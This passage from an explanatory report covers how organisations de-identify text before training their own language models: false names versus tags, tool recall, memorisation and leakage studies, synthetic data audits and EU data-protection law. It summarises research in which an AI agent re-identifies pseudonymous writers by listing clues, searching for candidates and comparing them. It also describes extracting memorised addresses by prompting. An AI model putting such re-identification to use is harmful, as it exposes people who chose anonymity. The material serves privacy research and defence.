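A hospital should still be careful about relying on the 2024 result. The researchers fine-tuned models on altered notes and tested them on notes altered in the same way, but staff would use the model on real notes. The models also have just over 100 million parameters and classify text rather than write it, so the experiments don't show whether a firm's writing assistant would confuse colleagues if it were trained on false names.

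### Tasks that need names, dates or links

Training on false details can work badly when the task is to recognise real ones. Vakili and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in which software trained to find identifying details in notes containing false ones scored an F1 of 0.728 on unaltered notes, compared with 0.862 after training on real notes. In a similar experiment on Swedish notes, the share of details found fell from 85% to 50%, with the largest drops for locations, clinics and full dates. This is probably because invented details taken from lists are tidier than what doctors type.

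Landes and colleagues got mixed results when they compared training on tags with training on false names. They fine-tuned their models to find identifying details in 1,304 medical records and scored them from 0 to 100. In one family of models, the largest version scored 98.4 after training on tags and 98.2 after training on false names. In a multilingual family, the scores were 97.7 for tags and 98.0 for false names. In the first family, the version trained on false names more often mistook medical terms, such as the thyroid hormone TSH, for places. But it treated "Gleason", the name of a cancer score, as a medical term, while the version trained on tags did not.

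Changing dates can cause errors when a model learns from the time between events. The tool in the 2024 Swedish study moves dates one or two weeks earlier or later. If software moves each date separately, a patient who returned to hospital after 25 days could appear to have returned after 39, and a model that predicts returns within 30 days would learn the wrong answer. A hospital can avoid this by working out the correct answers from the real dates first, or by moving all of a patient's dates by the same amount.

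Other tasks need links between records. A law firm that checks for conflicts of interest has to know when the client in one file is the opponent in another. Replacing each real name with the same false name throughout preserves this link in the training data, but a lawyer will ask about the company by its real name, which the training data no longer contains. The firm therefore needs an ordinary database search or retrieval for this task.

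In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on names, places and amounts, but did not train any. They replaced these details with numbered tags in the inputs to 11 public tests and restored the originals in the answers before scoring. Most scores fell by a few points, but on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models' scores also fell sharply.

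The kind of replacement mattered too. On multi-step reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered tags, about the same as with the original text. It scored 0.58 when every city became CITY, and 0.52 when the same mark replaced every identifying detail. With these simpler replacements, the model could no longer tell apart the people and places in a puzzle.

Some of the errors would be serious in a business. In one question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but after tags replaced both amounts, the model concluded that it had fallen. In another, the model answered with a tag it had made up instead of naming a country. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help. These are older models, and a newer one may make fewer such mistakes, but it still could not compare two amounts that tags had replaced.

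### What automatic de-identification misses

An organisation with millions of documents has to find the identifying details by software. The share that the software finds is its recall. With a recall of 99%, a million names leave

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,000 names

in the training data. At 97%, it is 30,000.

Vakili and colleagues' 2022 software found 97% of names in a test, but only 55% of full dates, 40% of phone numbers and 35% of ages. It marked about 26.9 million first and last names in the full archive, so if the test figures hold there, it missed roughly 800,000 more. Many of these would be repeated mentions of the same doctors and patients, but a model is more likely to memorise names that are repeated.

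Newer tools miss fewer identifying details. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites emergency department notes without these details. Four of the 3,000 rewritten test notes still contained a name, one of them a patient's. At the same rate, about 9,700 of the 7.25 million notes used to train NYUTron would still contain a name. The model did less well on other identifying details, removing all of them from 93% of the notes that contained any.

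A de-identification tool that works well on one type of document may not work as well on another. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared nine tools on 3,650 records from one medical centre. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.949 on general tissue reports but only 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. An organisation should test its tool on each type of document it plans to use.

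Developers can set the software to flag more words as identifying, but it then replaces more words that identify nobody. In the 2022 Swedish study, about 15% of the words marked as locations were not locations. If the software replaces "fracture" with a surname, the patient's injury disappears from the note.

False names make it harder than tags do to spot real names the software missed, because any name left in tagged text is obviously real. They also help protect a trained model's data, since someone who gets the model to produce a name doesn't know whether the person exists. Still, Vakili and colleagues cite researchers who trained software to separate the leftover real names from the false ones, and it did better than guessing but made many mistakes.

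### What still leaks when the names are gone

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, were among the first to measure how much personal information models leak after software has tried to remove it from their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, health care text and emails, and found that removal reduced the leakage but did not prevent it, partly because the software is imperfect and partly because removing more makes the data less useful.

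The usual membership inference test can't measure how much replacing names improves privacy. Vakili and Dalianis (2023) found that a leading version of the test detected no benefit from replacing names in a medical model's training data. The test scores a whole note, and most of the words stay the same. An organisation should therefore test directly whether the model reveals names. Even after names are replaced, a person who has a copy of someone's note might be able to show that it was in the training data.

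Removing some people's data from a training set can expose other people's data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, put email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it revealed, and trained it again. The same prompts then revealed other addresses, and stopped revealing any only after four such rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The researchers retrained models on unchanged data to check that chance didn't explain the result.

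Most of the newly exposed addresses were ones the original model had already been close to reproducing. A firm that retrains its model to honour one person's deletion request should therefore repeat its leakage tests for everyone else.

Adding addresses to the training data also increased leaks. With random sampling, a model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, while one trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of the extra addresses revealed had been in the data all along. In the most extreme case, adding other addresses raised the number recovered from a fixed group more than sevenfold. New text that shares part of an address, such as the same first name, seems to trigger the effect. Realistic false addresses might also trigger it, but Borkar and colleagues did not test them.

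Removing every name still leaves context that can identify a person. Colleagues of Lindqvist would recognise her from the K7 seals alone. *Anonymization by Design of Language Modeling* (2025) notes that a rare illness, a job and a place in a medical record may together identify a patient. HIPAA lists 18 types of detail to remove, but the list omits many indirect clues.

Language models have made such clues much easier to use. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and text by people who had not used their real names. With high precision, the agent identified users of the discussion site Hacker News and participants in interviews that Anthropic had published. The researchers say this would take a dedicated human investigator hours. They also built a method for matching people across two collections of text.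 A model lists the clues in each text, a search finds candidates with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates.

Among later papers, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also covers the Anthropic interviews, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers re-identifying anonymised text through web search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) looks for ways to alter text so that AI agents can't re-identify it.

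De-identification makes a trained model harder to attack, because the attacker must recover a passage and then identify the person in it. But a thief with a copy of the model can wait for better AI agents.

### Secrets with no name in them

The secret in the manufacturer's note is the curing temperature, and any treatment that removes it makes the note useless to an engineer. De-identification tools look for names, dates and places, so they would miss the figure of 140°C, which took the firm two years to find. They may also miss a formula, a price floor or a plan to close a factory. The firm could write its own list of codenames and figures to remove, but it would have to recognise each secret in advance, and removing them all would defeat much of the purpose of training.

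Replacement works better when the secret is an arbitrary label. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, tested it on computer names and network addresses, which can give an attacker a map of an organisation's network. They planted 20 identifiers, ten times each, in artificial security scan records modelled on those of a Brazilian incident response team. They then used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the records. In one version, software replaced each identifier with a code computed from the identifier and a secret key, so the same computer always got the same code.

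The replacement lowered the exposure of the original identifiers by 40–61%. In the largest model, exposure fell from 4.9 to 2.2 bits (chance is about 1 and the maximum is 6.7). These models were not trained on the originals, so the remaining exposure probably reflects how plausible those identifiers looked next to the alternatives. The models did not noticeably memorise the codes either. Training with an eighth as many updates, without any replacement, lowered exposure by a similar amount on average.

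It's unclear whether replacing identifiers made the models less useful, because they did little better than guessing at sorting security faults into four levels of severity, with or without the replacement. The software replaced identifiers only in fixed fields, so an address that an engineer typed into a description would have stayed in the data.

### Synthetic training text

An organisation can go further and train only on synthetic documents. Usually it fine-tunes one model on the real documents, has that model write new ones, and trains the final model on the new documents. Vakili and colleagues' 2024 paper cites GatorTronS, a medical model trained on synthetic text, as evidence that such models can perform well. But *Measuring the gap* finds that researchers disagree about how well synthetic notes capture a particular hospital's habits, and that several report lower performance. Those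 habits are often why an organisation trains its own model.

Synthetic text can also contain real records, because the generator may reproduce a passage it has memorised. The final model may then memorise that passage too. Software can search the synthetic text for long matches with the originals, but it will miss information spread in small pieces across many documents.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a newer audit aimed at those faint traces. The testers fine-tune a second model on the synthetic text and use it to judge which canaries were in the original data. They generate the canaries with an ordinary language model, set to choose words more randomly, so that the canaries are unusual but still read like documents. The testers can read the canaries freely because they contain nothing private. They can also plant the same canary several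 times to measure how well the process protects a secret that appears in several records.

Meeus and colleagues ran their own canary test on generated reviews and news. They point out that any such audit gives only a lower bound on the risk, because another attack might find more. Differential privacy gives an upper bound. If the organisation trains the generator with it, the same guarantee covers any amount of text the generator writes, as long as nobody uses the real documents again to choose or correct the output. Developers can then train the final model on the synthetic text as many times as they like without weakening the guarantee.

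As with any private fine-tuning, the privacy guarantee is weak for secrets repeated in many records, and the generator learns few new facts that it could include in the synthetic text. Private synthetic text therefore seems better suited to teaching a model to sort complaints by type than to teaching it the contents of the firm's files.

An organisation can avoid exposing any records by giving a general model only a description of its documents and asking it to write examples. A model trained on these examples can learn the documents' format, but it learns nothing about the organisation beyond what the description contains.

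### When European law treats the result as anonymous

De-identification also has a legal purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls it "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identifies people. The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it still applies if an organisation replaces names with codes that it can connect to people.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it must be insignificant, and so must the risk of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that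 the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A hospital would therefore need evidence from leakage tests, and a statement that it had removed the names would hardly be enough.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB that data with codes in place of names is not necessarily personal for everyone. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. Such data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people who wrote the comments. But the board could identify them, so it still had to tell them who would receive their data.

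By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that keeps the table linking Anna Price to Maria Lindqvist still holds personal data. The company that trains the manufacturer's model might not, if it has neither the table nor another realistic way to identify her. AI agents that can identify people from context make that second condition harder to meet.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* are still a draft, and the comment period ran until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that, under these guidelines, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Another EDPB draft, the July *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, suggests that developers who train on scraped web text consider synthetic, anonymised or pseudonymised data. It affects the public base models that most single-organisation models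 are built on, but doesn't cover an organisation's internal archive.

The law may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on a package of amendments. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
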